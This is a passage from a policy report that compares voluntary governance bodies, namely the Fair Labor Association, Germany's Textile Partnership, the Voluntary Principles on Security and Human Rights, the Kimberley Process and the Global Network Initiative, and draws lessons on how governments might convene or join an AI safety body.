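The code set out principles for inspections but left the companies and campaigners to decide how many factories inspectors would visit, who would choose them and who would pay. They gave themselves six months to design an association that would settle these questions, but took more than eighteen. Unions and several human rights groups wanted strict criteria, while the companies wanted standards loose enough for other companies to join, according to a critical account on the Marxists Internet Archive. Official negotiations stalled in the spring of 1998. The United Methodist News Service reported in *Partnership agreement falters on wage issue* (1998) that the November 1998 agreement came out of informal conversations among nine of the 18 members, without the main clothing union, UNITE.

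On 3 November Clinton (1998), in *Statement on the Agreement on Fighting Sweatshop Practices*, called the agreement a historic step and applauded the labour unions, among others, for answering his challenge. UNITE pulled out the next day. *Two more unions reject agreement* (Greenhouse, 1998) reported that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and a union of department store workers followed a day later. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which presses companies on behalf of religious investors, also refused to sign.

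They had three main complaints. The wage clause did not guarantee enough to meet a family's basic needs. Companies could keep manufacturing in countries such as China and Indonesia, which repressed independent unions. The inspections were too few and too friendly. In a statement quoted by Multinational Monitor, UNITE complained that companies would choose and pay the monitors and could exempt up to 95% of their factories from inspection.

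The Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association, Charter Document* (1998) mostly bears out the complaint about inspections. External monitors had to visit 30% of a company's eligible factories during the first two or three years, and then 10% a year, which the association could raise to 15% or lower to 5%. Even if the monitors never visited the same factory twice, they would need ten years to see them all at 10% a year, or twenty at 5%. UNITE's 95% is right only for a single year at the 5% rate. The company hired the monitor and proposed which factories to visit. The association's director could change the list, but had to apply a presumption in the company's favour.

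Other advocates of workers' rights supported the deal. The International Labor Rights Fund (1998) endorsed it a month later. Lenore Miller of the department store workers' union told Greenhouse that it was the best agreement of its kind she had seen, and that her union might still join. Roberta Karp of Liz Claiborne, who co-chaired the partnership, pointed out that the unions had already approved the code and the monitoring principles. This is a fair point about the code, which the charter adopted unchanged. But approving the principles in 1997 did not commit the unions to the inspection rules that half of the group later worked out without them.

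The suspicion about convening looks strongest here. Unlike the regulator in Segerson and Miceli's model, the White House had no law to fall back on. It had also spent two years publicising the partnership, so it had little to gain from calling the result inadequate. Clinton could still have withheld his praise unless the unions consented.

### The association without the White House

The charter gave six board seats to companies and six to unions and campaigning organisations combined, with a chair acceptable to both sides. No government had a seat. Because unions and campaigners shared their six seats, campaigners could fill all of them, and the association could start work without any unions. It incorporated in 1999 as the Fair Labor Association (FLA).

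The board could amend the code only if two-thirds of each side, or four of its six members, voted in favor. Three members of either side could therefore block a change, whether they were company representatives opposing a higher wage standard or campaigners opposing a lower one. Such a rule suits a body worried that its code will be weakened later, but it makes a weak founding code slow to improve. The association did not add a right to pay that covers basic needs to its code until 2011, thirteen years after the unions had walked out over the issue.

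Expelling a company also required the votes of two-thirds of each side, so three company representatives could block a competitor's expulsion. The board needed only a simple majority to certify a company or to suspend its certification for a 90-day review. The most severe consequence of expulsion was a public announcement of it, because the government had not backed it with fines, contract conditions or import rules.

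The government did supply money. The U.S. Department of State's *FY 1999-2000 Human Rights and Democracy Fund Projects* (2004) lists $739,000 to establish the association, more than seven times the $100,000 that the largest companies would pay in annual dues. In January 2001, four days before Clinton left office, the White House's *The Clinton/Gore Administration* (2001) announced another $750,000 for the association to recruit and accredit monitors, and $1 million for Social Accountability International, which ran a competing factory standard. The government also had an informal link to the association through its first chairman, Chuck Ruff, who had been Clinton's White House counsel (White House, 2001). A government with no vote can evidently still influence a body through people who move between them, though this link was short-lived because Ruff died in 2000.

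Federal support for anti-sweatshop work continued under the incoming Bush administration, but its annual budget fell from about $4 million in 2000–2002 to $2 million in 2003 and 2004, according to the U.S. Department of State. The association survived the reduction because it had charged companies dues from the start, ranging from $5,000 to $100,000 depending on their revenue. It had also gained support from universities, though their involvement led to a serious rival as well.

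### The students' rival

American universities license their names and logos to clothing companies, so, like buyers, they can require those companies to follow a labour code. In the late 1990s a student movement, United Students Against Sweatshops, pressed them to do so. The unions that had rejected the White House deal helped the students. UNITE offered staff support, funds and training, and the AFL-CIO gave $40,000 in 1999–2000, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015).

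In October 1999 the students and their allies announced the Worker Rights Consortium, which held its founding conference in April 2000. In its founding document, they presented it as an alternative to "company-controlled monitoring". Only universities could be members, and students, worker representatives and campaigning groups helped govern it, as the University of Michigan explained when it joined provisionally. Companies had no say in how it was run. The consortium investigated complaints about particular factories instead of certifying brands, so it could begin an investigation without a company's cooperation.

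Nike openly endorsed the FLA, and on 24 April 2000 its chief executive, Phil Knight, stopped his personal donations to the University of Oregon, which had joined the consortium, as Romano (2000) reported in the student newspaper. Campaigning groups inside the FLA objected in the International Labor Rights Fund's *Open Letter to Nike by FLA-Member NGOs* (2000), telling Knight that Nike's treatment of Oregon, Brown and Michigan looked like a warning to other universities. Competition between standards can lower them if companies are free to reward the more lenient body, as Nike had just tried to do.

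The FLA's rules nevertheless became stricter. Student critics had attacked it for letting companies hire their own monitors and for inspecting only 5% to 15% of factories, chosen in advance, according to the Carnegie Council's *Speaking with a Unified Voice* (2000). In 2002 the association stopped letting companies choose the factories and monitors, and it soon began publishing inspection results for each factory. These changes addressed two of the critics' main complaints within about two years of the consortium's founding conference. Campaigners and universities within the association had also asked for improvements, so competition from the consortium was probably not the only cause. But universities could now threaten to leave for another body, which the unions could not do in 1998.

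The consortium also became more ambitious. Its student allies proposed that universities buy only from factories that paid a living wage and respected the right to organise, the two demands over which the White House talks had failed. This went well beyond what the FLA required, and universities were slower to accept it. Some universities belonged to both organisations. Brown, for example, joined the consortium in 1999 and stayed in the FLA. Companies that supplied these universities had both organisations checking their factories.

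The unions' refusal to sign damaged the legitimacy of the body that the White House had started, but it may have done more for workers than signing would have. Signing would have given the unions one or two of the board's thirteen votes. Instead, they helped to build an outside organisation whose criticism the board had to answer. Its influence depended on universities being able to put conditions in their licences, and on a staff of investigators who could find out what was happening in a factory without the brand's permission. Critics of a body for frontier AI would find it harder to set up such a rival, because a laboratory can keep outsiders away from an unreleased model.

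The association has outlasted five changes of US president. The Fair Labor Association's *Annual Public Reports* describe it as a joint effort of universities, civil society organisations and companies, and it has extended its work to agriculture. In April 2025 its president publicly urged the US government to reverse its cancellation of international labour grants (Fair Labor Association, *FLA President Jeff Vockrodt troubled by elimination of ILAB grants*, 2025). By then the body was independent enough of the government that founded it to criticise a later administration. Its durability does not show whether its factories are much better than others, and MSI Integrity's general criticisms of such bodies apply to it too.

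### The German textile partnership

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. A year later the German development minister, Gerd Müller, called companies, unions and campaigners to a round table. On 16 October 2014 he launched the Partnership for Sustainable Textiles (Bündnis für nachhaltige Textilien, or Textilbündnis).

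Its demanding first action plan required members to meet social, environmental and economic standards at each stage of the supply chain by agreed dates. More than 100 days after the launch, the large companies, including Adidas, Aldi, KiK, Lidl, Otto, Puma and Tchibo, had not joined, and neither had the main retail associations, according to two campaigning coalitions (CorA-Netzwerk und CCC, 2015). The coalitions complained that almost all the companies that had joined were already known for fair production. A body like that risks adding very little, because its members would have behaved well without it.

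The ministry and the industry then renegotiated the text. The German retail association HDE compared the two versions side by side in *Darstellung der Präzisierung des Aktionsplans des Textilbündnisses* (2015). The October 2014 version committed members to goals within agreed requirements and deadlines, while the version of 13 April 2015 committed them to a joint process of pursuing the goals. The timetable still had all the standards applying to half of the cotton by the end of 2020 and to all of it by the end of 2024, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Nachhaltige Textilien*. But a footnote to the new plan, in Bündnis für nachhaltige Textilien (2015), allowed members to review and adjust the deadlines as they went along.

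The retail association called the revision a clarification. The development ministry (BMZ) was more candid, and wrote in *Das Bündnis für nachhaltige Textilien* (2015) that the revision was meant to let the wider industry join. Adidas and other large companies did join, and by August 2015 the body had more than 140 members. In 2017 the member companies accounted for about half of German textile retail sales, according to BMZ's *Textil-Maßnahmenplan der Bundesregierung 2017* (2017).

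| Date | Participants | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | None of the seven large companies named above | CorA-Netzwerk und CCC |
| August 2015 | More than 140 members | BMZ |
| 2017 | About 150 members, over 100 of them companies | BMZ |
| 2018 | About 130 members | BMZ |
| 2019 | About 120 members | BMZ |

Membership peaked at about the time the partnership began to ask more of its members. In July 2017 it announced 129 binding plans in which members set out what they would do about wages, child labour, chemicals and water. A ministry official moderated its steering committee (Bündnis für nachhaltige Textilien, *Textilbündnis-Mitglieder starten in die Umsetzung*, 2017). Over the next two years the partnership lost about 30 members. Campaigning groups that belonged to it say companies tended to withdraw when members discussed more transparency or stricter requirements. The dates fit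 this explanation, although some companies may have left for other reasons, such as insolvency or the cost of reporting.

These groups published their verdict in INKOTA's *Ende und Neubeginn* (April 2026). They concluded that the partnership had missed its central aim. They saw no demonstrable progress on living wages and little measurable progress on union rights or violence against women, and they complained that companies had not fundamentally changed their buying practices. During the 2023 wage protests in Bangladesh, the members could not even agree on a letter to the country's government. The campaigners did see value in eleven years of regular discussion and in some of the projects. They had always wanted stricter rules, so they were likely to be hard to satisfy, but they had also stayed in the partnership to the end, which gave them reason to show that their time had been well spent.

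The government's assessment is more favorable but reports few results. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Textildialog und Förderung der Nachhaltigkeit des kleinbäuerlichen Baumwollanbaus im Globalen Süden* (2026), the government credits the partnership with a combined public list of members' suppliers and with help for factories and cotton farmers. It also admits that spinning, weaving, dyeing and raw material production remain hard to trace. Without tracing, it is hard to see how anyone could have checked whether the target for all cotton was met by 2024.

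At the beginning of 2026 the partnership became a looser network, Dialogue and Impact for Sustainable Textiles. Participants sign a declaration of responsibility, meet once a year and start joint projects if they want to. In July 2026 the network had 87 business participants, 70 of them companies, compared with more than 100 companies in the partnership in 2017. According to INKOTA, members no longer have to report on their progress indicators, and there is no longer a combined supplier list. The Partnership for Sustainable Textiles' *Sustainable Textile Industry* (2026) presents the change as a response to new laws, including Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, which it says the partnership's work helped prepare the way for. That explanation is reasonable, but it is weakened by Germany's current plan to replace the act, which follows an EU-wide retreat on the same duties.

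Money played a part too. The ministry spent about €64 million from 2018 to 2026 on projects that covered the partnership, a government textile label called the Green Button and related work. The member companies never agreed to pay fees towards running the partnership, so when the ministry's budget shrank, nobody else was paying for the reviews and the secretariat. The FLA received far less public money but charged dues from its first year, and it has kept its inspections and its complaints procedure. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the FLA also had the universities' support. Still, a convener that wants the body to survive a budget cut would do well to make the companies pay early, while they still want the government's approval.

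### Did convening trade strictness for speed?

The first texts came quickly, in eight months in the United States and about six in Germany, but companies ended up with different terms. The Americans needed 27 months to agree on inspections, and the Germans needed a year to find terms that large companies would accept. Agreement can also come quickly without a government. Brands and unions concluded the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding agreement on building safety, within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, and no government was a party to it. The Accord was faster and stricter than the minister's partnership, though it was easier to agree on because it dealt with one country and one kind of danger.

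In both cases negotiators softened the terms to attract companies that had not joined, not because they were rushed. The German plan was strict at first and became weaker after six more months of talks. The American code survived 1997 with some help from the White House, and the inspection rules, which took the longest to negotiate, disappointed the unions. Any voluntary body has to choose between strict terms and wider membership, whether or not a government convened it. If the German plan had stayed strict, it would have covered only a small part of the market, made up of companies that already behaved well.

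A government adds its own preference for a large membership over good inspections, because ministers and presidents can point to a long list of members at the launch, while the quality of inspections becomes known only years later. It can correct for this by stating at the start which terms it will refuse to endorse or whose signatures it requires. Clinton set a deadline but no such condition, and Müller dropped his condition when the large companies stayed away. Inviting only companies, as the White House did for its 2023 AI commitments, makes agreement easier still, but then no participant has a reason to leave over weak terms.

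## What happens when governments sit as full members?

A government that joins as a full member votes on the rules and takes on duties of its own. In the clothing cases, governments only helped to start or fund the bodies that made the rules, and the rules applied to companies. The main example of full membership is the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, a code that the US and UK governments drew up in 2000 with oil and mining companies and campaigning groups. It deals with violence around oilfields and mines, which companies can't stop alone because police and soldiers often commit it.

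### Why the companies needed governments

During the 1990s, BP came under scrutiny for hiring Colombian security forces with a record of complicity in abuses. Critics also accused Shell of complicity in Nigeria's 1995 execution of Ken Saro-Wiwa, who had led protests against oil companies in the Niger Delta. Jerbi (2012), in *Assessing the roles of multi-stakeholder initiatives*, traces the Voluntary Principles to the campaigns that followed such cases. An oil company has no authority over troops that the host government posts at its sites, though it can dismiss private guards.

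The home governments had mixed motives. Bennett Freeman, a State Department official who helped create the Principles, wrote that Washington and London worried about the operations and reputations of their "flag companies". They had an economic and political stake in keeping those companies in Nigeria, Indonesia and Colombia, and they also wanted to promote human rights. These aims conflict when a host government resists pressure on human rights, because a home government that wants its oil company to keep its licence has a reason not to push hard.

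The code has three parts. Under one, companies should assess the risk that their security arrangements will contribute to abuses, which includes looking at the human rights record of the forces involved. The other two cover companies' dealings with state forces and with private guards.

### Who votes, and on what

Members of the Voluntary Principles Initiative belong to one of three "pillars": governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Newcomers start as "engaged" members without a vote, and become full members once they show they are carrying out the Principles or helping others to, according to the initiative's *Categories of Membership*. Only a government can chair the initiative. The governments choose the chair each year, normally for a single term, and the companies and the NGOs each supply a vice-chair.

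The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Governance Rules* (2024) define consensus as the absence of any objection from the full members present. If members cannot reach consensus, they can vote, and a proposal then needs the support of at least 75% of those present in each pillar. With nine governments present, seven would have to vote in favour, so it would take three to block a proposal. No single member has a veto once a proposal goes to a vote, though members who dislike open votes may drop it before then.

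The rules create no legal obligations, and much of what governments undertake is a matter of encouragement. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Guidance on Certain Roles and Responsibilities of Governments* still covers things no company could do. Governments should train their police and soldiers in human rights law and help companies avoid using individuals credibly implicated in abuses. They should support efforts to limit force to what is strictly necessary and proportionate, and allow companies to write the Principles into their agreements with the army or police. They should also investigate and punish abuses and see that victims have a remedy. Home governments mostly work through their embassies, raising the Principles with host governments and bringing companies and local groups together.

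Each government must also report every year on what it has done. It can publish the report or leave it on the password-protected part of the website. Governments must communicate something in public once a year, but they can choose what. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Government Pillar Reporting Guidelines* (2026) state that the reports are not meant to grade one member against another.

### The dispute over checking

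The initiative had no formal participation criteria until 2007, seven years after its launch. At a meeting in Washington that year, members agreed that everyone had to promote the Principles, carry them out or help others to, attend the annual meeting, report each year and answer reasonable questions from other members. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's current *Membership Obligations* (2026) also forbids members to quote or attribute what anyone says in the proceedings, or to give documents to outsiders unless the law requires it. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to discuss a shooting at a mine, but people living nearby may never find out whether anyone discussed it.

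Outsiders cannot bring a complaint, so victims need an NGO inside the initiative to take up their case, as Oxfam America did over a dispute in Peru that went to mediation. According to the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), a member with a concern about another member raises it first directly and then through the steering committee, which must agree by consensus that the information is reliable before formal consultations can begin. These can last six months, after which the matter may go to a full meeting of members, which can recommend changes or expel the offender. FIDH also points out that the initiative has no system for evaluating how closely individual companies or governments follow the Principles.

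The question of checking became more pressing when the initiative let host governments join. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Security, human rights and business* included a hopeful assessment that the change might bring in companies such as Petrobras of Brazil, Pertamina of Indonesia, and Sinopec and PetroChina of China. The NGO members issued a joint statement of "deep disappointment" because participants at the meeting that made the change had failed to agree on governance and accountability criteria. They had good reason to worry about admitting governments before agreeing on the criteria. A government with abusive soldiers has more to lose from strict criteria than most members, and the criteria are easier to settle before such governments can vote on them.

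The hope that new companies would join has not come true so far. None of those four is on the current member list, and neither are the governments of Brazil, Indonesia and China. Other host states did join, including Colombia, Ghana and Argentina.

Members of the Voluntary Principles on Security & Human Rights adopted governance rules at a special meeting in Ottawa in September 2011, according to the initiative's *Summary of Proceedings of the Plenary of the Voluntary Principles* (2011). Jerbi recounts that by then critics had complained for a decade about slow progress on the ground and weak monitoring, and that some people saw the initiative as an "exclusive club".

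Amnesty International eventually left because it could not see measurable progress by the companies. A participant who had represented Amnesty in the drafting recalls these arguments in *Moving Beyond Voluntarism* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2022). He says most companies stressed the word "voluntary", while most NGOs wanted measurement and firmer enforcement. The few governments seemed to prefer the ambiguity because it spared them another responsibility. This is one campaigner's memory, but it is a reason not to assume that a government will side with the stricter party, since member governments have to follow the body's rules too.

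He also takes the difficulty of measurement seriously. If women near a mine report fewer assaults by guards, the guards may be behaving better, or the women may have stopped going out or lost faith in reporting. A count of training sessions is easier to check but reveals much less. Some resistance to measurement was therefore reasonable, but this difficulty doesn't explain why only members should check each other.

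The obligations that the board approved in December 2025 require full members to present their successes and difficulties to one another, and to cooperate if the board asks for a compliance review. They do not require an outside audit.

### The members now

Britain took the chair from the United States on 21 March 2025. In its *2024 UK annual report on the Voluntary Principles* (2025), the UK Government promised to concentrate on working groups in the countries where companies operate. It had already supported such work with funding in Colombia, where a pilot at a Frontera Energy site, according to the report, brought together oil companies, an army division, civil authorities and the national human rights institution for the first time. The report credits the pilot with a new willingness to use less force in local disputes, but gives no figures.

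During the British year the Democratic Republic of the Congo became a full member, and more than 140 people attended the closing meeting in London in March 2026 (Voluntary Principles Initiative's *From Global Dialogue to Country-Level Implementation* (2026)). The initiative's new executive director, Steven Malby, was previously deputy head of the human rights department at the British foreign ministry.

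The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *How we are governed and operate* lists nine governments as full members: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mozambique is an engaged member. The Netherlands and Norway were members in April 2021 but are no longer listed. Three Norwegian companies, Equinor, Norsk Hydro and Yara, are no longer listed either. This suggests that a company's interest in such a body can depend on whether its home government belongs, though the companies may have had their own reasons for leaving.

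The United States still takes part in the Voluntary Principles. Its officials joined a mission to Mozambique in December 2025, and the State Department has one of the twelve seats on the board, although its entry names only a bureau, while the other eleven members have named representatives. But the United States gave notice in February 2026 that it would withdraw from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). It has also left the Open Government Partnership, which it helped to found in 2011. It may have stayed in the Voluntary Principles because they are useful to American companies such as ExxonMobil, Chevron and Freeport-McMoRan, which have expensive sites in dangerous places.

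The Voluntary Principles Initiative is moving its legal seat from the Netherlands to the United States. Its *Activities Report 2025/26* (2026) says the move will let it merge two organisations into one, cut costs and become "nimbler". The board approved the move at the end of 2024, and the new American entity was still applying for charitable status in spring 2026.

### What Mozambique could add

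Mozambique has large reserves of gas, coal and rubies, and faces an insurgency in its northern province of Cabo Delgado. Several companies there adopted the Principles long before the government did, and wrote them into memorandums of understanding with the government. Vandome and Vines (2021), in *Mozambique and the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, thought these efforts worthwhile but expected them to remain "small-scale, short-term and inconsistent" without leadership from the state.

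The reason is largely practical. A company can pay for human rights training for the unit that guards its site, but the army may soon replace that unit with soldiers who haven't had the training. Only the government can train the whole force, remove a commander or prosecute a soldier. Companies can ask for these steps in a memorandum, but they depend on the government to take them.

In September 2024 Politico reported that Mozambican soldiers based at the entrance to TotalEnergies' gas site in Cabo Delgado had detained, tortured and killed civilians in the summer of 2021, when the company had evacuated its staff. TotalEnergies said it had no knowledge of such events. The company was a full member of the initiative at the time, but Mozambique was not a member. If the report is right, the company's commitment did little to restrain soldiers it did not command.

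Mozambique's government has moved slowly. It first considered joining in 2015, signalled its intention to join in 2021, and became an engaged member in May 2024. Engaged governments must produce a national action plan on security and human rights. In December 2025, nineteen months after joining, the government was still reaffirming its commitment to developing one. Some of this delay may be sensible, since a plan the army had never seen would be worth little, and British officials describe meetings with dozens of officials from the justice, defence, interior and mining ministries.

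Membership does not make a government use the powers it has. Mozambique's justice minister led the country's delegation to London in 2026, but he does not command the army or the police. Vandome and Vines wrote their paper to show the government and companies the benefits of the Principles, but they still concluded that membership alone would not significantly improve human rights in the mining and gas industries. They thought improvement also required a free press and room for campaigners to work, because otherwise nobody could check what the soldiers did. A government that restricts both can attend meetings and file reports with little risk that anyone will contradict it.

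### The Kimberley Process

States have much more power in the Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds. In the late 1990s the UN Security Council drew attention to how diamonds paid for wars in Africa. Diamond companies feared a consumer boycott, and producing countries feared for their exports. Talks began in South Africa in 2000, where industry and campaigners took part on the same terms as governments, and the scheme started in early 2003. More than 70 countries now belong. They must pass laws to control the trade, issue export certificates and submit to review by other members. They may trade rough diamonds only with one another.

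Once the scheme was running, only governments could make decisions. Industry and campaigners sit in the meetings and working groups as observers, who can argue and investigate but not vote. In effect, governments cannot vote either, because the founding document requires consensus. If a government objects, the chair consults the members and tries again. The scheme has no fallback vote like the one in the Voluntary Principles.

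Requiring that no government object is demanding, even when each is unlikely to do so. If each of 70 governments has a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is 0.98^70, or about 24%. With nine governments it would be 83%. In practice governments influence one another, so the true odds could be better or worse. But if a proposal is aimed at a particular government, that government is almost certain to object, and its objection alone would block the proposal.

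This helps explain why the definition of a conflict diamond has stayed narrow. The founding document defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. That definition suited the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, where rebels were selling the stones, but it leaves out diamonds from a mine where the government's own soldiers beat or kill people. To include them, every member would have to agree to a rule that might apply to its own army. Campaigners and some governments, including the United States when it held the chair in 2012, have pressed for a wider definition, but the wording stayed the same for more than twenty years.

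In 2008 Zimbabwe's security forces killed a large number of small-scale miners while taking control of the Marange diamond fields. Because the killers worked for the government, the stones did not meet the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds. Members did restrict exports from Marange for a time, on the grounds that Zimbabwe was breaking the scheme's technical rules, and several Western governments used the need for consensus to delay a full resumption. A veto can therefore protect a high standard as well as a low one, as long as the objectors keep using it. On 1 November 2011 the members authorised exports from Marange by two companies operating there.

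Global Witness, a campaigning group that had helped create the scheme, announced on 5 December that it was leaving. It objected to a series of failures, above all the one in Zimbabwe, and called on the diamond industry to take responsibility for its own supply chains. As an observer, it could not have stopped the decision, and staying would have meant endorsing certificates it no longer trusted. Another founding campaigner, Partnership Africa Canada, left in 2017 after changing its name to IMPACT. It had joined the Voluntary Principles in 2011 and is still a member. The Voluntary Principles ask less of governments, but they give NGOs a vote and do not certify consumer products.

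Governments accepted a code that covers their own soldiers but demanded little of them, and the scheme they had to carry out through national laws left their soldiers out. An AI safety body with governments as voting members might well have to choose between covering military and police uses of AI with weak requirements and exempting them from stronger ones.

### Is slow consensus a fair price?

Both bodies started fairly quickly. The Voluntary Principles were being drafted in 1999, and the US and British foreign ministers announced the text in 2000. The Kimberley Process went from a first meeting to an international scheme backed by national laws in less than three years, which is fast for a negotiation among dozens of states. Fear of a boycott, UN backing and a World Trade Organization waiver helped. Both bodies were far slower to revise their rules. States seem able to move quickly when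 they all want an agreement, and a consensus rule matters most later, when some of them are content with the existing rules.

The Kimberley Process has the better claim to results. Jerbi reports that it has been credited with helping to reduce conflict diamonds to less than 1% of the world trade in rough stones. But the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme began, so part of the fall would have happened anyway. The scheme's narrow definition of conflict diamonds also keeps the figure low, because it excludes diamonds from Marange. The Voluntary Principles have no comparable figure. They have a better claim to fair participation, since NGOs can block a proposal, although having a vote did not satisfy Amnesty, which left.

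The Kimberley Process and the Voluntary Principles have both lasted more than twenty years, through many changes of government. The Kimberley Process is probably harder to leave, because a diamond-producing country that left would lose most of its legal market. The Voluntary Principles have continued with dues, a small staff and governments that find them useful, even after losing two European members.

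Defenders of consensus argue that host states will not take part without it. A diamond scheme needs customs officers in the countries that mine the stones, and a code on security needs the army's cooperation. If the other members could outvote Zimbabwe or Mozambique, those governments might refuse to join, or leave and withdraw their officials' help. A rule that a government has accepted is also more likely to reach the soldiers or customs officers who have to apply it. Without consensus, the result may be a stricter scheme among countries that were not causing the problem, much like the German textile plan before the large companies joined.

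This is a strong argument for letting a state refuse new duties, but a weaker one for letting it veto a finding that it has broken duties it already accepted, because it would then be judging its own case. The Voluntary Principles treat the two cases differently, at least on paper. According to FIDH, neither the accused member nor the member that brought the complaint takes part in a decision to expel. The Kimberley Process could adopt the same rule and still require consensus to change its definition of conflict diamonds. But the rule would not help when other members side with the accused government. In 2022, when Ukraine and several Western governments wanted to discuss whether Russian diamonds were funding the invasion, Belarus, Mali and others joined Russia in objecting to the agenda.

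## What happens when governments are kept out?

Russia could object to a discussion of its own diamonds because it had a seat in the Kimberley Process. The simplest way to prevent such objections is to give the state no seat. The founders of the Global Network Initiative chose this approach in 2008 because governments' demands on internet companies were the problem they wanted to solve. Clothing brands and unions did the same when they set up a factory safety body in Bangladesh in 2013, after the state had failed to keep factories safe. Neither body gave a government a vote, but governments and courts still shaped what both could do.

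### Why the internet companies left governments out

In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese police information about the email account of Shi Tao, a journalist who had sent a copy of a government censorship order to a website abroad. A Chinese court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In 2006 Google opened a censored search engine in China. MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative* traces the initiative to growing awareness of such cases in the 2000s.

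A company that faces such a demand alone is in a weak position, because the government can take away its licence or arrest its local staff. The initiative's members therefore agreed on a common way to respond. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written around its launch, companies promised to ask governments to put demands and their legal basis in writing, to tell users when a government had made them remove something, and to consider going to court. They did not promise to refuse every demand, since police sometimes have good reasons to ask for data.

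The same document states that governments "will not be members", though the initiative would ask them to support its principles. There are good reasons for this rule. Members have to discuss which demands to resist and how, and an official attending those discussions would learn the companies' legal tactics and perhaps the names of users. The official might also vote on whether a company was right to resist a demand from the official's own government. Campaigners from repressive countries would also have reason to stay away.

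A complete ban on governments avoids two problems with a milder rule that excludes only repressive ones. Under the milder rule, the members would have to decide every year which governments were behaving well enough, and an otherwise respectable government can also make secret demands.

One argument against a ban is that only a government can repeal a censorship law, and officials who never attend may never hear why they should. This argument is strong for the Voluntary Principles, since only a government can discipline its soldiers. It is weaker for internet companies, which mostly need governments to ask for less and can prepare their response without officials' help. The Global Network Initiative also meets governments elsewhere. It advises the Freedom Online Coalition and made eight submissions to governments in 2024, according to its *GNI Annual Report 2024*.

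### Congress pushes from outside

In February 2006 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives questioned Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco about their business in China. At another hearing in November 2007, the committee chairman, Tom Lantos, called Yahoo's executives moral "pygmies". Congressman Chris Smith, who had led the first hearing, had also introduced the Global Online Freedom Act, which was before Congress in 2007, as a witness recalled in the U.S. Congress' *Joint House and Senate Hearing, 114 Congress*. The bill would have restricted American companies from storing users' personal data in countries that censored the internet, and made them report what they filtered there.

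Companies, campaigners, investors and academics were drafting their principles at the same time, from January 2007 to June 2008. This fits Segerson and Miceli's model, but the threat of legislation then faded. *Advancing global Internet freedom*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, carried an article noting that lawmakers seemed to have stepped back and urging the rest of the industry to join Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.

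Few other companies joined. MacKinnon (2011), in *Testimony of Rebecca MacKinnon*, told Congress that the initiative had only five member companies more than three years after its launch. The three founders had added only Evoca and Websense, both far smaller companies. A weaker threat may explain some of the slow recruitment, but not all of it, because Cisco had faced the same hearing as the founders and stayed out. Cisco sold network equipment and had no email accounts to hand over, so it may have thought the principles had little to do with its business.

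Some directors of the initiative wanted a law as well. MacKinnon, who sat on the board, said legislation was clearly needed for companies that repeatedly showed no interest in human rights. According to Human Rights First, her fellow director Elisa Massimino told a hearing on Smith's bill that the initiative could help show where governments needed to reinforce voluntary action. A later version of the bill would have exempted companies in such an initiative from the bill's reporting duties, giving others a reason to join, but Congress never passed any version. People can therefore want governments kept off the board and still want them to regulate.

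### How the assessments work

Every two or three years, an outside assessor examines each member company of the Global Network Initiative. The company chooses the assessor from the initiative's accredited list and pays the fee. According to the initiative's *Assessment FAQ*, the assessor first reviews the company's systems for handling government demands and then studies how it dealt with particular demands. Before 2024, each assessment included eight of these case studies. The company may correct factual errors in the draft and suggest redactions before anyone else reads it.

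The report then goes to a task force of members drawn at random from the initiative's accountability committee, which reaches an initial judgement. The board makes the final decision on whether the company is "making good-faith efforts to implement the GNI Principles with improvement over time". If not, the board can order corrective steps, put the company under special review or expel it.

This is more outside scrutiny than Responsible Care had in its first decade, but the standard is lenient. It compares a company with its own past, so a poor performer that is improving can pass. The initiative admits that it can't tell whether a company with billions of users acted properly in every case. In the four rounds completed by 2022, the board found that every company it assessed was acting in good faith. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is because the members are conscientious or because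 the test is hard to fail, since the public reports combine the cases and leave most of them anonymous.

Competitors also have some protection from one another. The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter* provides for up to six directors from companies, three from NGOs, two from universities and one from investors, plus an independent chair. Finding that a company has complied, or expelling it, requires the votes of two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each group. With all thirteen seats filled, that is nine votes, including those of three of the six company directors. If the accused company's director has to step aside, three of the other five company directors could still block its expulsion. On a literal reading, the sole investor director can block either decision alone.

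People outside the initiative have less protection. Under the charter, the initiative is to set up a complaints procedure suited to its size. Until it does, staff forward any complaint about a company to that company. A dissident who believes a member gave his emails to the police would depend on an assessor happening to examine his case.

### What the assessors could not see

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described PRISM, a programme for collecting users' communications from American internet companies, and BULLRUN, an effort to defeat the encryption that protects online traffic. Secrecy rules had stopped companies from disclosing the orders they received, so the campaigners on the board with them had discussed government surveillance for years without knowing about some of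 the most important ones.

In July 2013 the initiative joined companies and campaigners in a letter asking the US government for permission to say more (Global Network Initiative (2013)). On 10 October the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that had helped to write the principles, resigned (EFF (2013)). EFF was no longer willing to sign joint statements with companies that might be hiding serious compromises, though it did not accuse them of keeping quiet by choice and acknowledged that many people in the industry disliked the secrecy. It also doubted that any audit, "no matter how independent", could uncover what a government did in secret.

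The objection was fair. The first full round of assessments, which covered Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, ended a few months later, and the board found that all three had acted in good faith. But the assessors could review only what the companies could lawfully show them, which excluded the orders the public most wanted to know about.

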